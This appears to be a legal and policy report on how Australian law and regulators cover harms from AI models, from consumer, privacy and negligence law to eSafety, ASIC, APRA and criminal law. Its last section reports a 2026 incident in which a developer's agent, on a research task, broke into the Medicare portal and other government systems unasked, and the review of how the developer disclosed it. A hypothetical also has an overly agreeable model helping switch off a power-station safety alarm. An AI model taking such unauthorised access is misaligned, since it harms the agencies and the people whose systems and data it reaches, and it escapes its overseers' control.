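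It also applies only to goods. The ACL counts computer software as goods, and in a case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that this includes software supplied online. But the court indicated that other parts of a digital product, such as data that a computer does not execute, might not be goods. Most people use a frontier model by sending requests to the developer's computers, which looks more like a service. Treasury thought Parliament could reduce the uncertainty by adding digital products to the definition of goods.

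If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the family can use the safety defect rules only if the chatbot counts as goods rather than a service. Even then, they may have trouble claiming for psychological harm, because the statute's definition of personal injury excludes mental impairment that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury thought a claim for lesser harm might be possible but noted that courts had not yet applied the rules to psychological harm. The planned digital duty of care may deal with such cases more directly.

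Manufacturers have several defences. One applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the goods were supplied, so a developer can't rely on it just because it failed to predict a particular output. Another applies if the defect did not exist at the time of supply, which makes less sense for a product that its maker keeps updating. An update could make a smart fridge dangerous a year after its sale, and Treasury suggested that this defence may need a technical amendment.

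If a foreign manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the ACL treats the importer as the manufacturer. This works less well for a chatbot that someone opens in a browser than for a physical product such as a robot vacuum cleaner, because the chatbot may have no importer.

The minister for consumer affairs can recall goods that may injure people and set mandatory safety standards for them. Treasury's review found no evidence that AI products needed such a standard yet. The ACCC already has many powers, including the power to seek injunctions, and the review rejected the argument that the speed and scale of AI justified giving it more.

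### Privacy

The Privacy Act 1988 governs the email to the stranger. Organisations covered by the Act may collect only the personal information they reasonably need. They must generally use and disclose it only for the purpose they collected it for, and they must take reasonable steps to protect it. The firm broke the disclosure rule, and perhaps also the security rule if it let the agent send files without any check.

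But the Act may not cover the firm, because most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt. leymish/labs' *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026) lists exceptions, such as health services and companies that trade in personal information. Separate rules under the Act protect tax file numbers held by businesses of any size, so a small accounting firm could be responsible for leaking the number but not the rest of the file.

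The electrician can complain to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which can order compensation, including for distress. In 2021 it set a compensation scale from A$500 to more than A$20,000 for people in immigration detention whose details the government had published by mistake. Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only intentional or reckless ones. One misdirected email would probably be neither, unless the firm already knew that the agent was sending files to the wrong people.

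The developer could avoid responsibility in two ways. If the agent works inside the firm's own email system, the developer may never hold the file. If the firm sends the file to the developer's servers overseas, the Act generally makes the firm responsible for what the developer does with it. The developer would have its own duties only if it had sufficient links to Australia.

Most of the regulator's best-known AI decisions concern collecting images of people's faces. In 2021 it found that the American company Clearview AI had broken the law by gathering Australians' photographs from the internet for facial recognition. It later made findings against the retailers Bunnings and Kmart. In early 2026 a tribunal partly overturned the Bunnings decision. It accepted that Bunnings could scan shoppers' faces to combat crime, but found that the company had not told shoppers enough about the scanning.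 In October the OAIC (2026) began investigating Shenzhen Qingcheng, which makes a phone app for smart glasses.

**The duty from 10 December 2026** to describe automated decisions in privacy policies covers far more than AI. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

- a computer program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it
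- the decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly
- the program uses that person's personal information

Even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count, and so can software that ranks job applicants for a manager who makes the final choice. Organisations don't have to publish source code or let people ask for a human review.

The Brisbane firm might have to disclose its use of the agent if choosing deductions counts as a decision that significantly affects the client. The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* notes considerable room for interpretation, so the regulator's guidance will be important. But *Automated decision-making transparency* (Rountree, Bloch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding. In any case, a notice in a privacy policy would not have corrected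 the return or stopped the email.

Leaving required information out of a privacy policy can bring a penalty of up to A$66,000, even without a leak or complaint, according to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026). Neely adds that the privacy regulator, the OAIC, reviewed about 60 organisations in 2026 and found a significant proportion in breach. On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices. *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026) describes the notices as a warning to the rental sector.

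The government has also begun consulting on a draft bill for the second round of privacy reform. The draft includes a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, according to iTnews' *Privacy Act overhaul to tighten 72-hour breach reporting deadline*. Organisations currently have up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Ending the small-business exemption, a change the government supported in principle in 2023, would matter more to the electrician.

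### Negligence

A person suing in negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the harm. The electrician could easily show this in a claim against the firm. Accountants owe their clients a duty of care, and a careful accountant would have checked the A$20,000 deduction before lodging the return. The firm's contract with the electrician would normally require the same care.

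The electrician would struggle at every step of a claim against the developer. Since the 1930s, manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people their products injure, but courts are much more cautious about purely financial losses. They consider, among other things, how well the claimant could have protected themselves. The developer would argue that the firm could have checked the return, and that the electrician can sue the firm.

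Proving fault is also difficult, because a wrong answer does not show that anyone was careless. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 returns, and human preparers make one in five of every 1,000. A court would probably not find the developer careless merely for releasing the agent. The electrician would need to show that a reasonable developer would have found and fixed this weakness, perhaps by testing whether the agent mixed up clients' files. The developer holds most of the evidence, and an expert to interpret it would cost far more than the electrician lost.

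The electrician must also prove causation by showing that the mistake would probably not have happened if the developer had taken more care. But an AI agent can respond differently to the same request, so running it again may not reproduce the fault. The developer could also blame the firm's instructions or how the firm had stored its files.

The European Commission proposed that courts presume causation in some AI cases, but later withdrew the proposal. Treasury found too little evidence to justify a similar rule in Australia, and argued that claimants should normally have to prove that the defendant caused their loss. That is a reasonable general principle, but it favours developers when they hold the evidence and each claim is too small to justify a legal dispute.

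The duties planned for frontier developers could make negligence claims easier. If a developer published a safety framework and then ignored it, an injured person could use the framework as evidence of what reasonable care required.

### Discrimination

Federal Acts prohibit discrimination on grounds such as age, disability, race and sex, and the Fair Work Act and state laws add protections. The duties fall mainly on employers and on organisations that provide goods, services or housing. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral requirement that disadvantages a group and is not reasonable in the circumstances. The supermarket's hiring tool, for example, could discriminate indirectly by marking down applicants for career gaps, which would disadvantage mothers.

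Complaints under the federal discrimination Acts go first to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle them. If that fails, a federal court can award compensation or order the organisation to change what it does. But a claim of indirect discrimination depends on how the software treats a whole group, and rejected applicants usually know only their own result.

The Fair Work Act is more helpful to workers and job applicants because if an applicant alleges that an employer rejected them for a prohibited reason, the employer must prove that it did not. An employer that cannot explain its own software may find that difficult. Australian courts have not settled how to identify the "reason" for a ranking that no person made.

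A company that only sells hiring software is not the employer, so discrimination law's main duties do not apply to it. It might be liable for causing or assisting the employer's discrimination, but this could be hard to prove if the company did not know its software was biased. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in December 2025 that the government was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias.

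The electrician has no discrimination claim on these facts. There might be one if the agent mixed up files more often for clients without English names.

### Work health and safety

Under work health and safety law, a business must protect its workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks to their physical and mental health. State regulators can inspect workplaces, order improvements and prosecute. Workers' compensation usually covers injured workers. The law doesn't cover the electrician's financial loss, but it does protect the firm's own staff. If the agent made so many mistakes that junior accountants spent every night correcting them, the firm would have to deal with the risk to their health.

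New South Wales has gone further with the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, which adds a duty to make sure that a business's use of "digital work systems" does not put workers at risk. The term means an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, a definition broad enough to cover ordinary rostering software.

A second new duty covers how such systems allocate work. It would apply, for example, to an app that gave a courier more deliveries than anyone could safely make. According to Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, this is the first time Australian safety law has directly addressed these systems. According to OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, the Act also expands the rights of people with permits to enter workplaces over safety concerns.

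Most of the changes will start at least one month after the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, issues guidelines, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. They will not apply in Brisbane, where the firm has only the general duty.

Workplace safety law may not cover the developer either. It puts duties on those who design, import or supply equipment for workplaces, but it is unclear whether software running on a computer overseas counts as equipment.

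### What the electrician could recover

| Loss | From the firm | From the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A$6,000 in tax | Nothing, because the electrician already owed it | Nothing |
| A$400 in interest and A$1,100 in repairs | Strong claim under the guarantees, contract or negligence | Weak claim, because the loss is financial and there is no contract |
| The firm's fee | Refund or reduction if the failure was serious | Nothing |
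| A$300 for identity documents, and distress | Privacy compensation if the Act covers the firm; otherwise a claim for the A$300, with distress less certain | Probably nothing, unless it held the file and the Act applied to it |

The electrician could take the financial claims to Queensland's civil tribunal, which hears minor disputes of up to A$25,000. Relying on the guarantees would be better than claiming misleading conduct. In a misleading conduct claim, but not in a claim under the guarantees, a court can reduce the firm's share of a financial loss if the developer was also legally responsible. The electrician would then have to pursue the developer, an American company, for the rest.

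The firm could sue the developer if its advertising was misleading, for example by promising that the agent never mixed up clients. A developer that warned customers to check every return would be much safer from such a claim. Treasury's advice that businesses make the limitations of AI clear to consumers is sensible, but these warnings may also help a developer pass the risk to the firm.

### Harms to many people, or to nobody in particular

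Suppose the agent made similar mistakes for 40,000 clients of 3,000 accounting firms, costing each client A$1,500, or A$60 million in total. Each client could claim from their own accountant, and the ACCC or members of a class action might pursue the developer if it had misled people. Otherwise, 3,000 firms would each be responsible for a small part of one developer's mistake. None of them would have much reason to investigate it, and the developer might never have to pay.

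*Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a submission to the Treasury review, argued that consumer law should give whoever can best reduce a risk an incentive to do so. For a fault in the AI agent itself, that would usually be the developer.

Class actions also need people who can show a loss. Widespread AI-generated disinformation could damage public debate without giving any one person a claim. Treasury listed disinformation and growing inequality among the possible harms from AI, but none of its six findings deals with them, because it was reviewing consumer law.

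Negligence is unlikely to fill this gap. In 2022 the full Federal Court held that the environment minister owed Australian children no duty of care over climate harm when deciding whether to approve a coal mine. A private AI developer is in a different position from a minister, but courts would probably be just as wary of a duty owed to almost everyone.

The table below leaves out criminal, online safety and financial services law.

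| Harm | Position | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A business's chatbot gives customers false information | Covered | The business is liable even if it took care |
| A professional does careless work with AI | Covered | Guarantees, contract and negligence all apply |
| A faulty robot injures its owner | Covered | The manufacturer or importer pays for safety defects |
| AI-set workloads injure a worker | Covered | Employers already have a general safety duty |
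| An AI agent leaks personal information | Partly covered | Many small businesses are exempt, and lawsuits for invasion of privacy require intent or recklessness |
| Software discriminates in hiring or lending | Partly covered | The law prohibits it, but victims may not be able to detect or prove it |
| A chatbot causes psychological harm | Partly covered | It may be a service, and the harm may not count as injury |
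| A shop uses personal data to charge some people more | Partly covered | This is not unlawful in itself, though the shop may have to disclose it |
| One model makes the same mistake for thousands of businesses | Partly covered | Each business is liable, but the developer often is not |
| A developer releases a model with dangerous abilities | Not covered until it causes harm | No duty to test it or get approval |
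| Disinformation damages public debate | Mostly not covered | No identifiable consumer with a loss |
| A model helps a stranger attack a power grid | Mostly not covered | The developer may owe the victims no duty of care, and causation is hard to prove |

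## What the online safety, financial and infrastructure regulators can do

The electrician's rights depend on someone noticing a mistake and complaining. Some regulators can act earlier, because they license organisations or can order them to change how they work. The eSafety Commissioner does this for online services, two financial regulators do it for banks, insurers and advisers, and the Department of Home Affairs does it for essential services such as electricity. None of them needs an AI Act to do this, but they supervise services and operators and have much less control over the underlying AI models.

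### How eSafety deals with a fake nude image

Suppose a student in Hobart uses a nudify app to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude, then posts it on a website. The classmate can complain to eSafety because the Online Safety Act 2021 treats fake intimate images like real ones. eSafety can then send a removal notice to the website, its hosting company or the student. Whoever receives the notice normally has 24 hours to take the image down and risks a civil penalty for ignoring it. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man who had posted deepfakes of prominent Australian women to pay A$343,500.

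A removal notice deals with one image, and the app that made it can make another in seconds. Since late 2026, eSafety has also been able to order the removal of an app or website, or have it blocked, if it exists mainly to make fake nudes or people mainly use it for that, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The September exposure draft of this law, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), aimed the notices against these apps and websites at app stores and search engines. That makes sense because the makers of these apps can be hard to find, while Apple and Google have businesses in Australia. But the notices would not cover a general-purpose image generator that can make fake nudes among many other things.

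eSafety can also send a company a transparency notice, which requires it to explain in writing how it protects users. It can penalise a company that does not answer. Under the 2021 rules, however, a company that honestly describes poor safeguards has not broken the law by having them.

Industry codes are stricter. Industry associations draft them, and the eSafety Commissioner registers a code if it gives the community adequate protection. If a draft falls short, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. eSafety can then direct a company to comply with the code or standard, or ask a court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

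### Codes for chatbots and image generators

A standard that took effect in December 2024 requires high-risk AI image and text generators to guard against making child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. It also covers websites that distribute AI models, so it has some effect on open-weight models. Further codes, most of which began applying to AI services in March 2026, cover material that is legal for adults. An AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, must check users' ages if it can produce sexually explicit conversation.

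The clearest result came from a British company whose nudify websites drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety formally warned the company in September 2025 that it was breaching the standard, and by late November it had withdrawn its services from Australia, though people in other countries could still use them.

In October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to four companies that run AI companions, including Character.AI. Six days after eSafety announced the notices, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s having open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States, so the notices were at most part of the reason.

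eSafety's influence is harder to judge in the Grok case of January 2026. Users of X had asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and eSafety began investigating. X then restricted the feature, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it. These cases suggest that eSafety can change what a company does in Australia when the problem is visible and easy to describe. They provide less evidence about whether it could find a subtle fault in a model by itself.

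### The digital duty of care

The digital duty of care, which ministers listed among their AI safety priorities in July 2026, is now law. Parliament passed it on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that it takes effect in a year and replaces the online codes. The powers over nudify apps started earlier.

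An official summary, the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), says a review found that the 2021 Act had not kept up with changes online. One reason is that complaints concern particular posts and people. Rys Farthing told a Senate committee that Australia was looking at specific pieces of content "rather than looking at how platforms engineer risk", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*.

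Complaints work especially badly for chatbots. Suppose a 14-year-old talks to an AI companion every night and it begins to encourage self-harm. The conversation is private, so other people may not know about it. Deleting the conversation afterwards would not stop the companion from saying much the same thing to another child.

A duty of care requires the company to look for this danger before anyone complains. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft requires a written risk assessment at least once a year, and another before any change that could add new risks. Before giving its companion a memory, for example, a company would have to consider whether remembering a child's secrets makes the child more dependent on the companion. The company must then do what is "reasonably practicable" about the risks, which depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the company knows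 or should know, and which remedies exist. Cost is considered after these factors, and matters mainly if it is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

eSafety does not approve these assessments. It can ask for one and get it within 30 days, order the company to fix a problem, or seek a penalty. It could also require reports on how a service performs against a benchmark that eSafety chooses. In effect, eSafety could make a chatbot company publish how often its product gives dangerous answers to a distressed teenager, which is close to the independent evaluation planned for frontier developers, except that the company would run the test.

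In October, the House added a rule about chatbots through an amendment from Kate Chaney. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) notes that the rule covers only chatbots that both simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence on them "in place of human relationships", which is narrower than some headlines implied. The rule does not ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. It should not cover a friendly homework tutor. Proving that a chatbot fostered dependence could be difficult, since a child may use a companion heavily because they were already lonely.

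The Greens' conditions for supporting the bill in the Senate included much higher penalties. ABC News reports that the maximum rose from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. For the developer with US$20 billion in revenue, that is up to US$1 billion, more than the US$600 million it could face under the European Union's AI Act.

The law also aims to let people sue, although *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes this as a right to sue social media companies. If that right extends to chatbots, the teenager's family would no longer have to argue that a chatbot counts as goods.

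Critics think the duty will lead to censorship. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The objection has some merit for chatbots, because the draft's list of seriously harmful material includes anything that "instructs illicit drug use", which a cautious company could read as covering advice on avoiding an overdose. The bill that reached the Senate excluded some material, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined how the exclusions should treat health and harm-reduction advice.

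### Which AI developers have the duty

The government intended the duty to be broad. The Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (May 2026) said that it would cover many generative AI services, including chatbots and image generators. The September draft also listed services that let people make material with AI and share it online. According to So, the law does not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website.

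The draft places the duty on whoever provides a service or can control it from day to day. Whether that includes the developer depends on how people access the model.

| How people meet the model | Is the developer responsible under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| The developer offers its own chatbot to the public | Yes, as the provider |
| Another company builds a companion app on the model | The app company is. The developer is only if it has day-to-day control, which is open to argument |
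| Someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home | Probably not, though the website that distributes it may have duties |
| A bank uses the model to assess hardship applications | Probably not, because an unfair refusal is not one of the listed harms |
| The developer tests a prototype in its own laboratory | No, because nobody offers it as a service |

The companion app is the most important uncertain case. Its maker chooses the character's personality and the age checks, but the model's developer trained the model and may be able to cut off the app's access. The app maker will probably have fewer resources, so the duty could fall mainly on the company less able to fix the model.

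The duty could cover some dangers that have little to do with social media. Under the draft, seriously harmful material includes instructions for committing a crime. A developer could therefore breach the duty if its public chatbot explained how to attack a power grid, even if nobody carried out the attack. It would be hard to hold the developer liable in that case under consumer law or negligence. But the draft does not list an AI agent breaking into a computer network as a harm.

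Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* points out that the required risk assessment is wider than the duty, because the assessment must identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks". Read literally, that would include the risk of a chatbot giving bad tax advice. The firm questions what else companies would have to assess. eSafety could clarify this in guidelines, and will need to, because companies will lose the more specific instructions in the codes.

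### ASIC and the bank's hardship system

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses lenders, financial advisers and other financial businesses. Licensees must act "efficiently, honestly and fairly", whether a person or a computer does the work. A lender generally has 21 days to respond to a hardship request. If the invented bank's hardship system started rejecting people with irregular incomes, or stopped sending replies, ASIC would not have to show why the software failed. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered National Australia Bank and a subsidiary to pay A$15.5 million for failing to respond on time to 345 hardship requests. A faulty AI system could cause the same breach on a larger scale, though that case was not about AI.

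ASIC has also applied these general duties to technology. In 2022 the Federal Court found that the financial advice company RI Advice had breached its licence duties by managing cybersecurity risks poorly, even though the law did not mention cybersecurity. The law does not currently mention AI either.

Company directors have a separate duty of care and diligence. In the Centro case of 2011, the court found that directors had breached it by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. It held that they could not rely solely on their staff and auditors. A board that approved the hardship system without asking how often it was wrong would risk a similar breach. But directors owe this duty to the company, not its borrowers, so ASIC would have to argue that the system foreseeably exposed the bank to harm.

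In October 2024 ASIC published a review of AI at 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and advice. The licensees reported 624 uses in operation or development in December 2023, and 57% of these were less than two years old or unfinished. About 61% of the licensees planned to use more AI within a year. Nearly half had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling consumers about AI. One licensee used a model from an outside supplier to predict who would default on a loan, but could not see which facts about an applicant affected the score.

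The review found that most systems helped staff make decisions rather than replacing them, which is reassuring. However, 23 firms cannot represent the thousands that ASIC licenses, and the figures predate the widespread use of AI agents. The finding about policies is probably the most useful, because a firm without a policy on bias in 2023 was poorly prepared for later uses of AI.

### APRA and the bank's suppliers

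The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation funds so that they stay sound and keep operating. Its operational-risk standard, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025. It requires a bank to identify its critical operations, such as payments, decide how long customers could tolerate losing them, and plan to stay within that limit if a system or supplier fails.

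The standard also affects AI companies through their contracts. A bank must keep a register of its material service providers and submit the register to APRA. If the bank pays an outside company to assess credit applications, it must treat that company as a material provider unless it can justify not doing so. The contract must then give APRA access to information about the service and the right to visit the supplier. An American developer that wanted this work would have to accept those terms for the bank to comply with the standard.

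This is a practical way to influence a foreign company, though it has limits. If the bank buys lending software from a Melbourne firm that uses the American company's model, the contract that gives APRA access rights is with the Melbourne firm. The bank must still manage risks further down the supply chain, but it may learn little about the model. Any sanction also falls on the bank, and it can be expensive. After hackers stole the data of 9.7 million current and former customers from the health insurer Medibank in 2022, APRA made Medibank hold another A$250 million in capital.

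If several large banks used one developer's model for payments or fraud checks, a faulty update could disrupt them all at once, and no bank could solve that problem alone. APRA could see from the banks' registers that they relied on the same developer and tell each bank to have a backup, but it could not order the developer to withdraw the update. Britain and the European Union have given financial regulators direct oversight of technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. Australia has no equivalent power, and adding one would be a modest change compared with a new AI Act.

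### Power grids and other critical infrastructure

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care and banking, but has no special rules for AI. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent decide when to charge and discharge large batteries. The company must have a written programme for managing serious risks to its assets, including risks from cyberattacks, staff, suppliers and physical hazards. Its board must approve an annual report on the programme. The risks that someone hijacks the agent or that its developer suddenly cuts off access would belong in the programme.

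If a cyber incident significantly affected the electricity supply, the company would have to report it within 12 hours, or within 72 hours for a less serious incident. But if the agent made a bad decision with no unauthorised access or interference, the event might not count as a cyber incident.

An AI provider can have duties of its own under the Act, because one of the 11 sectors is data storage and processing. A company in that sector may be covered if it commercially stores or processes data for a government, or important data for another critical infrastructure operator. The asset must be in Australia, so a cloud provider's data centre in Sydney could qualify but a developer's servers in California would not. A developer that rents computers in Sydney is a harder case, because it might count as operating the service without owning the building.

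Even where the Act covers an AI provider, it protects the continuity and security of the service. The provider would have to guard against hackers and power cuts, but would not have to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. In an emergency, the government can also direct companies that manage part of a critical asset. These might include the developer of the battery agent, if it ran the agent for the electricity company. The government can use these powers only as a last resort during an incident, so they don't replace regular supervision.

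### Five deadlines for one incident

If someone tricked an AI agent at the invented bank into exposing customers' files and stopping payments for a day, the bank might have to make several reports.

| Report to | Trigger | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency | Cyber incident with a significant effect on a critical asset | 12 hours |
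| APRA | Critical operation down for longer than the bank's own limit | 24 hours |
| APRA | Material information security incident | 72 hours |
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Data breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess it |
| ASIC | Significant breach of licence duties | 30 days |

The overlap is partly reasonable, because the agencies use the reports for different purposes. A single online form that sent each agency the details it needs would still save the bank time during an incident. More seriously, the table lists five duties for the bank and none for the developer, even though the developer may be the only company that knows the same trick works on other customers' agents.

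eSafety, the ACCC, the privacy regulator and the media regulator have met as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum since 2022 and have published joint papers on large language models. ASIC and APRA work with the Reserve Bank and Treasury through a separate council. Neither group can give a member new powers or decide who should lead on a model that causes problems in all their fields. Fraser found it unclear who would coordinate the government's AI priorities, and noted that the government had spent 15 months and A$200,000 convening an expert advisory body before scrapping it in February 2026.

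Some regulators also have more money and technical experience than others. The government raised eSafety's base funding to A$42.5 million a year in 2023, while ASIC spends several hundred million a year and recovers most of it from the industry it regulates. ASIC and APRA have long examined banks' risk models. eSafety knows more about online abuse, but it will soon have to judge whether a chatbot company did everything reasonably practicable to make its model safe, which is partly an engineering question.

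eSafety may have to do so during a reorganisation. *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that the government might replace the single Commissioner with a committee, as the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, prepared to leave. A committee could bring in technical expertise that one person is unlikely to have. The AI Safety Institute could also help, as it has begun testing frontier systems (GovTech Review, *Government's AI safety priorities announced*, 2026).

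Hiring more staff would not make any regulator responsible for the whole model. Suppose a developer releases an update that makes its model more eager to please. AI companions start encouraging teenagers' worst ideas, a lender's assistant approves loans people can't afford, and an engineer's assistant agrees to switch off a safety alarm at a power station. eSafety, ASIC and Home Affairs could each investigate one of these cases, and each might conclude that the company it supervises had used the model badly. It could take months for anyone to notice that the cases had the same cause.

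eSafety comes closest to having power over the cause, because from late 2027 it should be able to order a developer to make its own public chatbot safer. It could not do the same for a model that the developer sells only to businesses, or one that it has not released. Those are the strongest grounds for the proposed AI safety regulator, which could leave hardship decisions to ASIC and payment failures to APRA.

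## The Medicare portal incident of June 2026 and the criminal law

The AI agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI model working on a research task. No Australian regulator was supervising it because no Australian organisation was using it. The incident led to the six duties announced in November, and the government is also considering whether to change the criminal law.

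### From the entry to the apology

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and pays welfare benefits, publishes health figures through the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which anyone can use. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

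Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then found a weakness in the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also got into three other government systems that month, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

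The agent did not get much from the portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything or kept its access. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that the government had no evidence of access to personal records either. Albanese said in September that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public account did not confirm this, but OpenAI had mentioned the test file in its private email to the agency two weeks earlier.

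According to Information Age, the agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models, while CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) says it bypassed safeguards during training. Both could be true, but a court judging OpenAI's conduct would want to know which mattered more, because running an agent without safeguards is a choice, whereas a safeguard can fail even if carefully designed.

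The public learned of the entry 97 days after it happened.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody. OpenAI had recorded the entry by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff had read its email, Services Australia |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Also the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials |

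OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address for security tips from the public. Staff found it the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

On 24 September Albanese made the incident public and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He ordered a review, which he said would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, and Kwon apologised again to the parliamentary committee in October.

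### What the rapid review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* listed five areas for recommendations, including reporting rules, the duties of AI companies and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter similar incidents. The government announced the results less than seven weeks later. The review was not independent, because some of the agencies that carried it out had also handled the incident.

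PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but the company's engagement since then constructive. It also finds that the government had tested its incident procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them for a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences for policy and regulation early enough.

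This helps to explain the nine days in the table. Services Australia treated the email as a report of a weakness in a website, which it was, and began checking and fixing it. An ordinary hacker usually wants money or secrets, so officials can judge how serious an attack is by what the hacker took. By that measure the June break-in was minor. It was more alarming as evidence that a leading developer's agent could break into a government system without anyone asking it to, and without the developer noticing for weeks. The review predicts more incidents, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

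Three of the 18 recommendations directly concern the law, and Bot Mutiny quotes them. Recommendation 3, on mandatory incident reporting, overlaps with one of the six duties. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reporting of incidents and near misses, such as protections similar to the existing "limited use" rules for cybersecurity. Those rules generally stop agencies from using what a company tells them about a cyber incident to seek civil penalties against it. Recommendation 8 is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider changing the criminal law by making the worst regulatory breaches a crime, creating a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, or both.

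### Why the existing computer offences fit badly

Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some experts wanted OpenAI charged under current law. The most obvious charge would be unauthorised access to restricted data, a Commonwealth offence with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it and knew that it was unauthorised.

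Causation might not be hard to prove. The Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute, treats people as causing access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and whoever started the agent arguably did that. Intention and knowledge are much harder, as three versions of the facts show:

- A researcher tells the agent to break into the portal. The researcher is guilty, just as if they had used any other hacking tool.
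- A researcher asks for spending data, sees the agent trying to break in and lets it continue. A prosecutor could ask a jury to infer intention and knowledge from that.
- A researcher asks for spending data and nobody watches what the agent does. No person intended the access or knew about it.

The known facts look most like the third version. Patrick (2026) points out in *Criminal bots* that an AI bot has no legal personality and cannot go to jail, so the agent cannot be guilty. OpenAI did not become guilty by finding out in August either, because the intention and knowledge must exist when the access happens.

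OpenAI does have legal personality, but a company acts and thinks through people. The Code attributes to a company what its employees, agents and officers do within their authority. "Agent" here means someone who acts on the company's behalf, and almost certainly does not include software. Prosecutors would also have to show that the company authorised or permitted the offence. They could do so through its directors or senior managers, or by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking or failed to require compliance.

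Prosecutors have rarely used the corporate culture rule. They could argue that OpenAI had a culture of letting poorly supervised agents operate on the internet, but they would still have to explain how that amounted to intending this particular access and knowing it was unauthorised. The Code also has a corporate negligence rule, which lets a court consider a company's management and supervision as a whole. That rule would suit the case much better, but it applies only to offences that a person can commit by negligence, and unauthorised access is not one of them.

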